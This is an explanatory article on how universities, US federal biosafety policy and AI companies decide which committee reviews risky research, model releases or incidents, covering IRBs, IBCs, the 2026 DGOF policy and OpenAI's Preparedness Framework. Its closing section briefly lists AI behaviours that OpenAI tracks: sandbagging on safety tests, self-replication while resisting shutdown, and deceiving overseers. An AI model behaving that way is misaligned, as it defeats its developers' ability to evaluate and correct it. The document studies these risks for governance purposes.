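# How organizations route concerns between ordinary ethics review and catastrophic risk review

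## What are the two kinds of review, and why do organizations keep both?

Universities, hospitals, funding agencies and technology companies review risky projects before the work starts or the product ships. Most of this is ordinary ethics review, which concerns harm to identifiable people or groups, such as the volunteers in a drug trial or the users of an app. A smaller and newer part, catastrophic risk review, concerns rare events that could kill very many people, such as a pandemic that begins in a laboratory, a mass-casualty attack, or an AI system that its developers can no longer control. Organizations usually give the two jobs to different bodies, so they need routing, which means deciding which body, if any, reviews a given project, launch or incident.

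A trial from the summer of 2025 could have gone to either kind of review body. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives novices the practical skills that a bioterrorist would need. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked without instruction in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks together modeled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half the volunteers had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading AI models of the time, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial found no benefit from AI on its main measure. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, but so few people finished that the trial could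 easily have missed a real effect.

A committee that protects research participants would ask whether the volunteers understood what they were agreeing to, whether they could quit without losing their pay, and who would see the logs of everything they typed. A biosafety committee would want a list of the cells, bacteria and viruses on the benches, and a plan for spills. A catastrophic risk committee would first ask what happens if the volunteers succeed. *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research* (Arık and Michl, 2025) lists typical questions from such committees, including whether the work produces knowledge that criminals or terrorists could use and whether it could lead to a biological weapon.

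Hong and colleagues got all three kinds of scrutiny. A commercial ethics board, Advarra, approved the protocol and every amendment, and the team thanked a biosafety committee in the paper's acknowledgements. A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security did the job of a catastrophic risk committee, though it did not have that title. It commented on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. To limit the danger, the team had volunteers make a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapies, and the tasks did not together form a working procedure.

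### The research committees

An institutional review board (IRB), which most other countries call a research ethics committee, protects the people whom researchers study. Congress made these boards a condition of federal research money in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service had followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis for decades and withheld treatment. The Food and Drug Administration's rule in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, requires at least five members with varying backgrounds. Isidor's *IRB members should be knowledgeable, diverse* explains that one must have mainly scientific concerns, one mainly nonscientific concerns, and one no tie to the institution. Most federal agencies share a regulation known as the Common Rule, which is reproduced in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial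 Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Under it, a university's officials may reject a study that the IRB approved, but they may not approve one that the IRB did not. The IRB may also suspend or end a study if the researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) protects laboratory staff, neighbors and the environment from the organisms grown in the lab. IBCs date from 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for work with recombinant DNA. Biologists had just learned to splice genes between species, and a year earlier, at the Asilomar conference in California, they had agreed on containment rules for their own experiments. NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes committees of at least five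 members with the expertise to assess biohazards, including at least two outsiders to represent the surrounding community. An IBC can block work too, though sometimes only after the work has begun. Under the current guidelines, researchers must wait for approval before starting riskier experiments, but they may begin some low-risk ones on the day they file the registration form.

A catastrophic risk committee protects people who have no connection with the project. Arık and Michl date these committees in the life sciences from 2011, when research groups in Wisconsin and Rotterdam studied how H5N1 avian flu, a virus with a reported mortality rate of 60%, might become transmissible. The US government's biosecurity advisers then had to give guidance on publishing such results. Officials came to call such work dual use research of concern (DURC), meaning legitimate life sciences research whose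 results someone could directly misapply to cause serious, widespread harm. A 2014 policy on institutional oversight, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, gave universities a role in overseeing this research.

The local US committee for this work is the institutional review entity (IRE). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires it to have at least five members who know enough life science to judge research that could make a biological agent more dangerous. An IRE has less power than an IRB. It writes a risk-benefit analysis with the researcher and sends it to the funding agency, which decides whether to fund the research. The dual-use committees that Arık and Michl studied have even less power, since they only give advice.

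### The company counterparts

AI companies have bodies of both kinds, and mostly choose the members and powers themselves. Ordinary review falls to an ethics board or to a responsible-AI office, a permanent staff team that checks products against the company's principles. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". Such bodies are common in business generally. Arık and Michl cite a survey from more than a decade ago in which 74.4% of the 500 largest US corporations had an ethics committee, compared with 42.1% in Australia.

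Schuett and colleagues break the design of a board into five choices:

- what it is responsible for (advising directors, overseeing model releases, supporting risk assessments, receiving whistleblowers and so on)
- whether it sits inside the company or is a separate legal entity
- who its members are
- how it votes, and whether its decisions bind the company
- what money and information it gets

Much of the argument is about where a review board sits and whether its decisions are binding. An outside board is more independent, and a contract can oblige the company to follow its decisions, although the worst legal consequence of defying them is liability for breach of contract. An inside board learns more about what is going on in the company, but senior management can dissolve it at will, and its members have less protection if they recommend something unwelcome.

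The examples in the 2023 paper are dated, but they show how much the choices mattered. Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members, an annual budget of $20 million and the power to overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett and colleagues knew of no other board whose decisions were binding. Microsoft's AETHER Committee advised the company's leadership. Google closed its external council a week after announcing it, amid protest over its membership. Nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes tasers, took the strongest action they could and resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

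A frontier safety committee handles catastrophic risk review. It applies the company's frontier safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's committee is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which oversees the company's Preparedness Framework and advises leadership. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in 2023 because of what they expected future models to be able to do, not in response to a past abuse like the Tuskegee syphilis study.

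### Why not one committee?

Schuett and colleagues were writing about ethics boards, but the harms they had in mind were threats to the lives of large groups, including unlikely threats. They suggested that a board could act as an IRB responsible for safety and ethics in general. A single board like this would have no routing problem, because every concern would go to it. Organizations have mostly kept ethics review and catastrophic risk review separate instead, for four reasons that are not equally strong.

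The plainest reason to keep both is expertise. An IRB includes a nonscientist because part of its job is to judge whether an ordinary person could follow the consent form. That member will rarely be able to say whether a mutation would help a virus spread. Five virologists, however, may not be good judges of whether an undergraduate feels free to walk out of a paid study. Schuett and colleagues considered having an ethics board review a company's risk management, but conceded that most members would lack the very specific expertise this takes.

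Secrecy is another reason to keep the committees separate, though a weaker one than it looks. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to post the minutes of every IBC meeting since June 1, 2025 on a public website, and the agency's draft replacement encourages them to open the meetings to the public. IRE members, by contrast, may have to sign non-disclosure agreements, because a detailed discussion of how an experiment could go wrong may be useful to an attacker. But NIH allows redactions in IBC minutes, and a single committee could presumably hold a closed session for its few sensitive cases.

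Caseload is harder to get around. Most projects are routine, and ordinary review has shortcuts for them. Under the Common Rule, one experienced IRB member can approve a minimal-risk study alone, though only the full board can reject one. NIH plans a similar shortcut for IBCs, which may not delegate at present. Under its proposed biosafety rules, a single member could approve work with, for instance, well-characterized cell lines (NIH, 2026). Catastrophic risk review is slow by design. The federal panel above the IREs has a target of 90 days per project, and no organization could put every questionnaire study through a process that long.

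The committees differ most in how they weigh harm. An IRB works largely through consent and fairness. Its members check that volunteers accept the risk knowingly, that researchers have kept it as low as they can, that it is reasonable given the expected benefit, and that the burden does not fall on people who are easy to pressure. Under the Common Rule, they also leave out possible long-range effects of the resulting knowledge when they weigh risks and benefits. This approach does not carry over to a pandemic, whose victims did not consent to the research.

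Suppose a study with 153 volunteers has a one-in-a-million chance of starting an outbreak that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 deaths. No IRB would approve a routine study that it expected to kill ten participants. But the possible outbreak adds almost nothing to each volunteer's risk, so a board that looks only at participants would find nothing wrong. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance, so the catastrophic risk committee has to argue from scenarios and expert judgment, and reasonable members will give estimates a thousand times higher or lower than their colleagues'.

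### What the division costs

When an organization has two review bodies, someone has to decide where to send a concern before either body reviews it. Whoever decides has to guess what a committee would conclude before it has done its work. This decision also lacks the usual protections. IRBs and IBCs have outside members, minutes and rules on conflicts of interest, but often one person does the sorting. In US research on dangerous agents, the scientist who wants to do the experiment makes the first decision.

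Separate bodies may also rely too much on each other. Schuett and colleagues warn that if other teams rely on an ethics board, they might assess risks less thoroughly themselves, and the same could happen between two committees that each believe the other is handling the difficult part. NIH seems to think coordination still needs work. It describes IRBs, IBCs and animal care committees as the three pillars of institutional oversight, omitting the IRE, and in slides on its biosafety reform, NIH (2026) asked the public how to strengthen coordination between IBCs and other review bodies.

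Sorting can go wrong in three ways.

- **Under-referral** is failing to send a concern to catastrophic risk review when it belonged there. Had Hong and colleagues used a dangerous flu strain in place of their harmless virus and shown the plan only to an IRB, the board might have approved the consent forms and never discussed the strain.
- **Over-referral** is sending a concern to catastrophic risk review when ordinary review would have sufficed. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, half of them with ChatGPT's help. The laboratory's human-subjects board approved it. A catastrophic risk committee would probably have added delay and little else.
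- **The unreviewed case** reaches nobody.

A study can go without either kind of review more easily than it might seem. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work on biosecurity-relevant problems entirely on screen, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. If a privately funded team repeated the study, an IBC would have nothing to inspect because no organism would be involved. The July 2026 US policy largely does not regulate purely computational work. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that human-subjects research without federal funding may not need formal review, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive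 Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), federal biosafety policy generally does not cover private research outside a list of controlled agents and toxins. The team could quite possibly start without showing its plan to anyone. AI also helped novices most in this study design, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a strict comparison.

It is hard to tell how often each error happens, partly because one is easier to see than the other. A researcher whose project waits three months for an unnecessary review will complain, but a project that should have gone to catastrophic risk review and did not will nearly always end without incident, and nobody will learn that the routing was wrong. The evidence consists mostly of rules, surveys and case records, with few controlled studies. Rules state what people should do, surveys depend on what committee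 members remember and will admit, and case records cover only the failures that came to light. There is even less evidence on dual-use committees. Arık and Michl, who relied on focus groups and interviews, call the literature very scarce.

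## How do research institutions decide which committee reviews an experiment?

US research institutions decide which committee reviews an experiment mainly by following federal rules. The rules require projects with certain features to go to specific committees, and a project with several of these features goes to several committees.

- Research on human participants goes to the IRB.
- Work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that someone has spliced together or made in a laboratory, goes to the IBC.
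- Work that might make a biological agent more dangerous goes to the IRE.

Researchers can usually tell in advance whether an experiment needs review by an institutional review board (IRB) or an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), because they know whether they will recruit volunteers or splice a gene. To decide whether it needs review by an institutional review entity (IRE), they have to predict what the experiment might produce and how much harm the result could do to people not involved in it. Most of the difficulty in routing research comes from this prediction, and the US government has rewritten the rules for it three times since 2014.

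The IBC trigger has a different weakness in that it depends more on technique than on danger. The current NIH guidelines don't require IBC approval to grow an unmodified disease-causing bacterium, though many institutions send such work to the committee anyway. NIH has proposed extending the guidelines to unmodified agents that cause human disease, and to toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause illnesses such as mad cow disease). Public comment closed on October 19, 2026. The proposal was still a draft in November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for the school's researchers.

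### When several committees must approve

The standard case of joint review is human gene transfer, in which researchers put genetic material into a person, usually to treat a disease. Such a trial needs review by an IRB because it has human participants, and by an IBC because the NIH guidelines cover clinical research as well as laboratory work. Both committees must separately approve the trial before the team may enroll anyone.

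Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry the new gene into the patient's cells. An institutional review board (IRB) would ask whether a very ill patient understands that the treatment may not help. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) would ask whether the patient could pass the virus to a nurse or a family member, and how the clinic will dispose of its needles. A hospital that has never run a genetics laboratory still needs an IBC for a gene therapy trial, and may hire a commercial one.

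Sometimes the IRE trigger could apply too. Suppose the treatment is a live virus that kills tumor cells, and the team has altered it so that patients' antibodies do not destroy it before it reaches the tumor. Under the July 2026 policy, disrupting a protective immune response to an agent is a potentially dangerous outcome. The trial would probably not count as dangerous research, because a virus that escapes antibodies in a cancer patient is still far from being able to harm a whole society. But the researcher would have to make that determination in writing. The U.S. Government encourages institutions to put IBC members on the IRE, which should help when both committees review a project. The policy has no similar provision for IRBs.

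### The high-risk route from 2014 to 2025

In March 2012, the US government told its funding agencies to search their own projects for dual use research of concern (DURC). A 2014 policy from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) extended the search to universities. It covered only research that met two conditions, according to OSTP's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). The research had to directly involve one of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the plague bacterium, in a form that was not weakened, and it had to be reasonably likely to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

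Scientists had to tell their employer if a project raised these concerns. The institution then had to evaluate the project and tell the government if it agreed, or risk losing federal money. OSTP's Andrew Hebbeler told Medical Xpress (2014) that scientists had to make the first assessment because they know their research best and because new concerns may arise after the government has finished its own review. According to the same report, officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents, which are among the most feared pathogens, and found that only a handful met the criteria.

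In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services issued separate rules for deciding whether to fund experiments like the H5N1 work of 2011. The rules applied to research likely to produce an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and did not include a list of agents. They placed the review within the department, at a level above the university. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found the principles reasonable but thought the department could strengthen the review process.

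Researchers therefore had two sets of high-risk rules to check. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged them into one policy with two categories. Category 1 replaced the DURC rules and had a wider scope. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, whether researchers made a dangerous pathogen worse or turned a less dangerous one into a pandemic threat. In both categories, routing depended on whether the agent was in scope, whether the experiment might have one of the specified outcomes, and how serious the resulting risk was. Category 2 work also went to a department-level federal review group. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticized the government's rules as too weak, gave this version an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance.

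The new policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement, which took more than 14 months. The order also introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research." After the order, NIH stopped funding such work in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended all other projects that met the definition and told everyone with an NIH grant to check their ongoing research, according to a summary by the University of Maine. Some researchers welcomed the order, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts complained its wording was vague and too broad.

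### What the July 2026 policy covers

The policy of July 20, 2026 retires the 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents. It bars federal money for DGOF research and sets up a review for research that comes close. A project is DGOF research if it meets two conditions. One is that it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting protective immunity to the agent, or making a vaccine against it less effective
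3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other protective measures, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The other condition is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that disrupts the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. Harm from the spread of dangerous information can also count. If the research would help develop medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm.

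Potential DGOF research has the same list of outcomes and the same condition about society, but a weaker link between the experiment and the outcome. It is enough that the work "could potentially result in" one of the seven. The policy also has wording on how likely the outcome must be, which excludes results that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. A researcher therefore has three possible answers:

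| Determination | Link to one of the seven outcomes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| DGOF | The project aims at the outcome, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it, and society could suffer serious harm | No federal funding |
| Potential DGOF | The project could potentially lead to the outcome, and society could suffer serious harm | Federal funding possible after local and national review |
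| Neither | The outcome is highly unlikely, or the harm to society would not be serious | Negative attestation, and then the usual funding process |

The boundary between DGOF and potential DGOF matters most because DGOF research is banned, while potential DGOF research is only delayed. The policy is slightly inconsistent about this boundary. It has a procedure for funding potential DGOF research, and national reviewers must make sure that a project does not meet the DGOF definition. But its glossary describes the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" either DGOF or potential DGOF research. Read literally, this would require a team to change its experiment until it was no longer even potential DGOF, so the procedure would never fund research that still was. The drafters probably did not intend that, but a university lawyer could reasonably ask whether they did.

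### A flu proposal under the new policy

A virologist might want to know whether seasonal flu could become resistant to a new drug. She plans to look for resistance in the laboratory, study it with engineered versions of the virus, and compare the results with samples she will collect from patients who have taken the drug. The institutional review board (IRB) reviews the study because it involves patients, and the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews it because it uses an engineered virus. Under the 2014 policy, the institutional review entity (IRE) would not have reviewed the study, because seasonal flu was not one of the 15 agents the policy covered.

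Under the 2026 policy, the virologist must choose one of the three answers before she applies for federal money, and attest to her choice in writing. She must consider "biological, physical, technological, informational, epistemic" and other risks, though the policy does not define epistemic risk.

The list of outcomes includes resistance to a useful drug, but colleagues could still disagree about how to classify her project. One might argue that she is deliberately seeking a resistant virus, so the project is DGOF and no agency may fund it. Another might reply that vaccines and older drugs would still work against this virus, so an escape would not seriously harm society and the project is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF. She decides that potential DGOF is the safest answer. If she had chosen "neither", the policy would not have required her to show the project to the IRE.

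Because she thinks the project may qualify, she and the IRE must write an initial risk-benefit analysis before she submits the proposal. They would consider what might happen if the resistant virus escaped or if someone else reproduced it from her published results. They would also consider a benefit, which is that doctors would learn which signs of resistance to watch for.

Each institution that proposes DGOF research must name an official as its contact for that research. The university attests that the virologist's determination is correct, and the contact certifies that every application for federal funding is accurate and truthful, including those with a negative attestation. A large university could submit thousands of applications a year, and the policy does not specify how closely the contact must examine each one.

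NIH would review the attestations for any proposal it is considering funding and look for projects that researchers and universities have misclassified. It would then ask the virologist and the IRE for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan must include any changes to the experiment needed to rule out DGOF research. The IRE might suggest, for instance, that she work with a weakened strain. The plan could also restrict who enters the laboratory, strengthen its computer security, and require her to alert journal publishers before she submits a paper.

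Proposals reach national reviewers only after passing scientific review. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that a virologist works on an application for months before learning whether the national reviewers object.

NIH passes her documents to the independent third-party review body, a single national panel that will serve all federal funding agencies. Its members are to include government officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology and medicine to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. Members must have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and defense agencies will be able to contribute information. The panel is independent of the researcher and her university but less independent of the government, because the funding agencies set it up.

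The 90-day target starts when the panel receives the documents and applies only "to the extent practicable". In a declared health or farming emergency, or when national security depends on the research, senior officials can request a 30-day review. The panel must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, without sensitive details. The policy calls the panel's advice a "final recommendation" but does not require the agency to follow it.

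If NIH funds the project, the virologist must follow the risk plan, and the IRE checks at least once a year that she does. Suppose that in the tenth month she finds that her resistant virus also infects a kind of cell that the original could not. If this makes the project riskier than the reviewers assumed, she must stop and notify the IRE, the university's contact and NIH, which decide whether to change the plan or review the project again. If the work may now meet the full DGOF definition, she must stop immediately and notify all three within 24 hours.

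An ordinary project can also become potential DGOF research after it has started. The researcher should then halt the work, write the initial analysis with the IRE and inform the agency, but the policy sets no deadline in hours.

A researcher who fails to recognize and report unanticipated dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research may lose her current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and her university may face the same penalties. The penalties also apply to deliberately false statements that a project does not involve DGOF research. The policy also makes compliance "material" to federal payments. That term comes from the law against defrauding the government, and its use could expose institutions to lawsuits.

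If the virologist had answered "neither", her main risk of detection would have been the agency's check, followed by a possible audit. The national panel may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but it has no required minimum, so it could audit very few.

A researcher who answers "neither" instead of "potential DGOF" avoids adding at least two documents to her application and perhaps three months to her wait, but she risks her career if she is wrong. It is hard to predict which incentive will be stronger, and it may depend on whether researchers ever see the panel punish anyone.

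### From a list of agents to a judgment of consequences

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2014 policy. The larger change is that the new policy drops the list of agents. Cobb's (2026) summary for members of a federation of biology societies, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the potential consequences of research. The new rules apply to any microorganism that can harm any living thing, as well as to toxins and infectious material such as prions.

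The idea dates back to at least 2013, when one commenter on OSTP's draft policy proposed dropping the list and reviewing all research with any of the seven effects. Of the 18 comments on widening the scope, seven were in favor and eleven preferred the proposed scope or a narrower one. Eight warned that a wider scope would hurt research. But one institution that already screened all of its recombinant DNA and high-containment work for dual-use risks reported that a wider scope would add no burden. OSTP kept the list because this kind of oversight would be new to many institutions, and promised to reconsider once they had some experience with it.

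A list of agents misses whatever its writers did not think to include. The 2014 list of 15 agents left out the SARS coronavirus, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. It also left out weakened strains, even if an experiment might restore their strength, and genes from a listed agent that a researcher had moved into an unlisted one. Commenters raised the last two gaps before the policy was final. Lists work especially badly for organisms that do not exist yet. The 2026 policy explicitly covers mirror organisms, which nobody has made. These hypothetical microbes would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and some scientists fear they could spread unchecked because existing organisms have no defense against them.

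Still, a list has practical advantages. Anyone can check it in a minute, and biologists at different institutions will get the same answer. The result also depends less on the applicant's honesty and imagination. With a list, officials in 2014 had a few hundred projects to look through, whereas the 2026 policy requires an evaluation of every life sciences project at an institution with federal life sciences funding.

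Without the list, the outcomes do not exclude many experiments, because much ordinary research involves one of them. Biologists routinely give bacteria a gene for antibiotic resistance to see which cells have taken up new DNA. Others adapt a human virus to mice to test a vaccine. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the result could seriously harm society, which is the vaguest part of the definition. A virologist who is excellent at predicting what a mutation does to a virus may have no particular skill at predicting what the virus would do to hospitals or trade. She also has a personal interest in the answer because she wants the grant.

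The pause that began in 2025 suggests what can happen when people apply vague wording. NIH and other funders paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused studies concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. If they are right, much of the pause was over-referral. The pause is weak evidence about the 2026 policy, though, because officials chose the projects under the executive order's definition, without the IREs or the national panel. The figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous projects nobody flagged.

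Lipsitch's view of the rules has become less favorable. In a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he said the 2026 policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told the same reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, a comment Huxiu also reports.

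Dropping the list was a reasonable response to its gaps, but a policy can also require review for certain agents and use judgment for everything else. Researchers can then identify other projects that need review, but cannot argue that a project involving a listed agent should be exempt. The 2024 policy partly did this by combining specified agents with a broader category for pandemic potential. The University of Utah had already written a procedure for its biosafety committee to apply that policy. There was almost no time to learn how well it worked before the executive order changed the government's approach.

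### What exists now, and what institutions need by January 2027

Much of the process the virologist would follow may not exist yet. The national review panel was due by October 18, 2026, and the agencies' guidance by November 17, counting from July 20. The government released the policy on July 28, but even counting from then, both deadlines had passed by the end of November.

Neither the guidance nor the panel seems to have appeared by early December, although the evidence is limited. In a list whose latest dated entry is from November 16, one day before the earlier guidance deadline, Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for agency guidance. An agency may have published something since then, or the government may have appointed a panel without announcing it.

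NIH told grant holders in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it would lift the suspension once both the guidance and the review panel were in place. It could then process the flagged projects under the new rules. Until then, the paused projects cannot get a decision, and some have been waiting since the middle of 2025.

Universities have their own deadline of January 16, 2027, which is 180 days after July 20. By then, an institution with federal life sciences funding must have:

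- an IRE
- an official contact for DGOF research
- annual training for its researchers, with a record of who has accepted and complied with the policy
- written procedures for identifying DGOF and potential DGOF research in all of its life sciences work, whoever pays for it

The procedures must be in place before any proposal marked as potential DGOF can go to a funding agency. Agencies also have until January to write the new conditions into their grants and contracts.

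Two inconsistencies in the policy make the deadline harder to plan for. One section requires an IRE only at institutions that propose or support research with DGOF potential, while another requires one at any institution with federal life sciences funding. A small college whose only grant is for studying pollination may not know whether it has to find five experts on dangerous pathogens. The policy also gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance in one section and 180 days in another. Guidance on day 120 would have given universities 60 days to set up their committees and procedures. If the agencies take the full 180 days, the guidance will be due on the same day as the committees.

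## How do AI companies decide what goes to a catastrophic risk body?

An AI company has to decide which kinds of risk its catastrophic risk body covers, and then which models and launches the body must review. Either decision can cause the body to miss a concern. If the body does not cover political persuasion, for example, it will not hold back a chatbot for being very good at changing people's votes. Even a body that covers biological weapons will miss a dangerous model if staff think the latest update is too small to send for review.

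AI companies write most of these rules themselves, though laws in California and the European Union now set some minimum requirements. Companies have an advantage over universities because they can test a model before releasing it, whereas a virologist has to predict what her experiment will produce. But a company still has to decide which risks to test for, and a model can do harm inside the company before testing is finished.

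OpenAI has a separate group for severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Google instead divides its reviews mainly by what it is launching, with one forum for new models and several other reviews for the products built on them.

### Which risks OpenAI's group covers

Teams other than the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) handle most ordinary concerns at OpenAI. OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit describes platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor how the models behave in public use and act against violations. A separate preparedness team forecasts and measures capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe. The SAG, whose members come from across the company, evaluates risk levels, thresholds and safeguards.

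The group's main rulebook is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI gives its closest attention to what it calls Tracked Categories, which it measures at every launch that the framework covers. A capability belongs there if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

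1. plausible: there is an identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm
2. measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm
3. severe: a plausible scenario in this area would reach the level of severe harm
4. net new: people could not already cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with older tools such as those available in 2021
5. instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it

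Help with biological weapons meets all five criteria fairly easily. A terrorist could ask a model to troubleshoot failed laboratory work, and specialists can write questions to test how good its answers are. An epidemic could kill thousands. A novice with the tools of 2021 would probably have failed. Once a virus has started to spread, nobody can undo its release.

The other Tracked Categories are cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the AI itself more capable. Self-improvement fits the criteria less neatly because faster research does not directly cause deaths. OpenAI argues that new capabilities and risks could appear faster than its staff can find and limit them, and that the company might then lose control of the AI.

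Some of the criteria have little to do with how dangerous a capability is. One is whether OpenAI can measure the capability, which depends on the state of its testing. The lack of a good test doesn't make a risk smaller, but the criterion has a practical purpose. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and without a test its members would be relying on impressions.

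The year in the fourth criterion matters because a long series of small improvements might never count as new if OpenAI compared each model with the tools of the year before. Comparing models with the tools of 2021 captures the combined effect of those improvements. But the framework gives 2021 only as an example, so OpenAI could presumably pick a later year.

A risk that fails even one criterion stays out of the Tracked Categories, however severe it is. OpenAI may then make it a Research Category, which means that staff work on describing the danger and learning to measure it. There are five of these:

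- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions, enough for something like a major cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, or performing differently in safety tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or AI systems that oversee the model
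- nuclear and radiological weapons

The SAG receives periodic reviews of the Research Categories and can recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI also lists possible responses for each category. For long-range autonomy, the listed response is to require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions), but only if the model has already reached a threshold in a Tracked Category.

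A Research Category has no thresholds of its own. If a model became much better at copying itself but at nothing else on OpenAI's lists, the SAG could see the test results, but the framework would not automatically require safeguards. OpenAI's listed response is to make self-replication a Tracked Category, which it would have to do before the safeguards were needed.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a very severe risk outside the Tracked Categories. OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological capabilities until April 2025, when it moved them to the research list. It reasoned that much of the necessary expertise is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI still tries to stop its models from helping with such weapons and tests whether they refuse. In the same revision, it removed persuasion from the framework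 entirely, leaving it to its usage rules and misuse investigations.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides. The executives who want to release a model therefore also decide which kinds of risk can delay it.

### Which launches the group must see

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each Tracked Category. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it could open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

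OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested something close to this. OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background, while most of the trial's volunteers had almost no laboratory experience, and a company and a research team can get different answers about "novice uplift" because of that difference. OpenAI also compares the model with the tools of 2021, while the trial compared AI with the internet of 2025.

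The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risk. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company
- any agentic system, meaning AI that takes actions as well as answering questions, that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it
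- a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- a small update, or a smaller model derived from a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

The last example is slightly circular, because staff can hardly know that a small update is unexpectedly capable until they have tested it. Under the framework, if OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, versions derived from it ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to think their capabilities have increased significantly.

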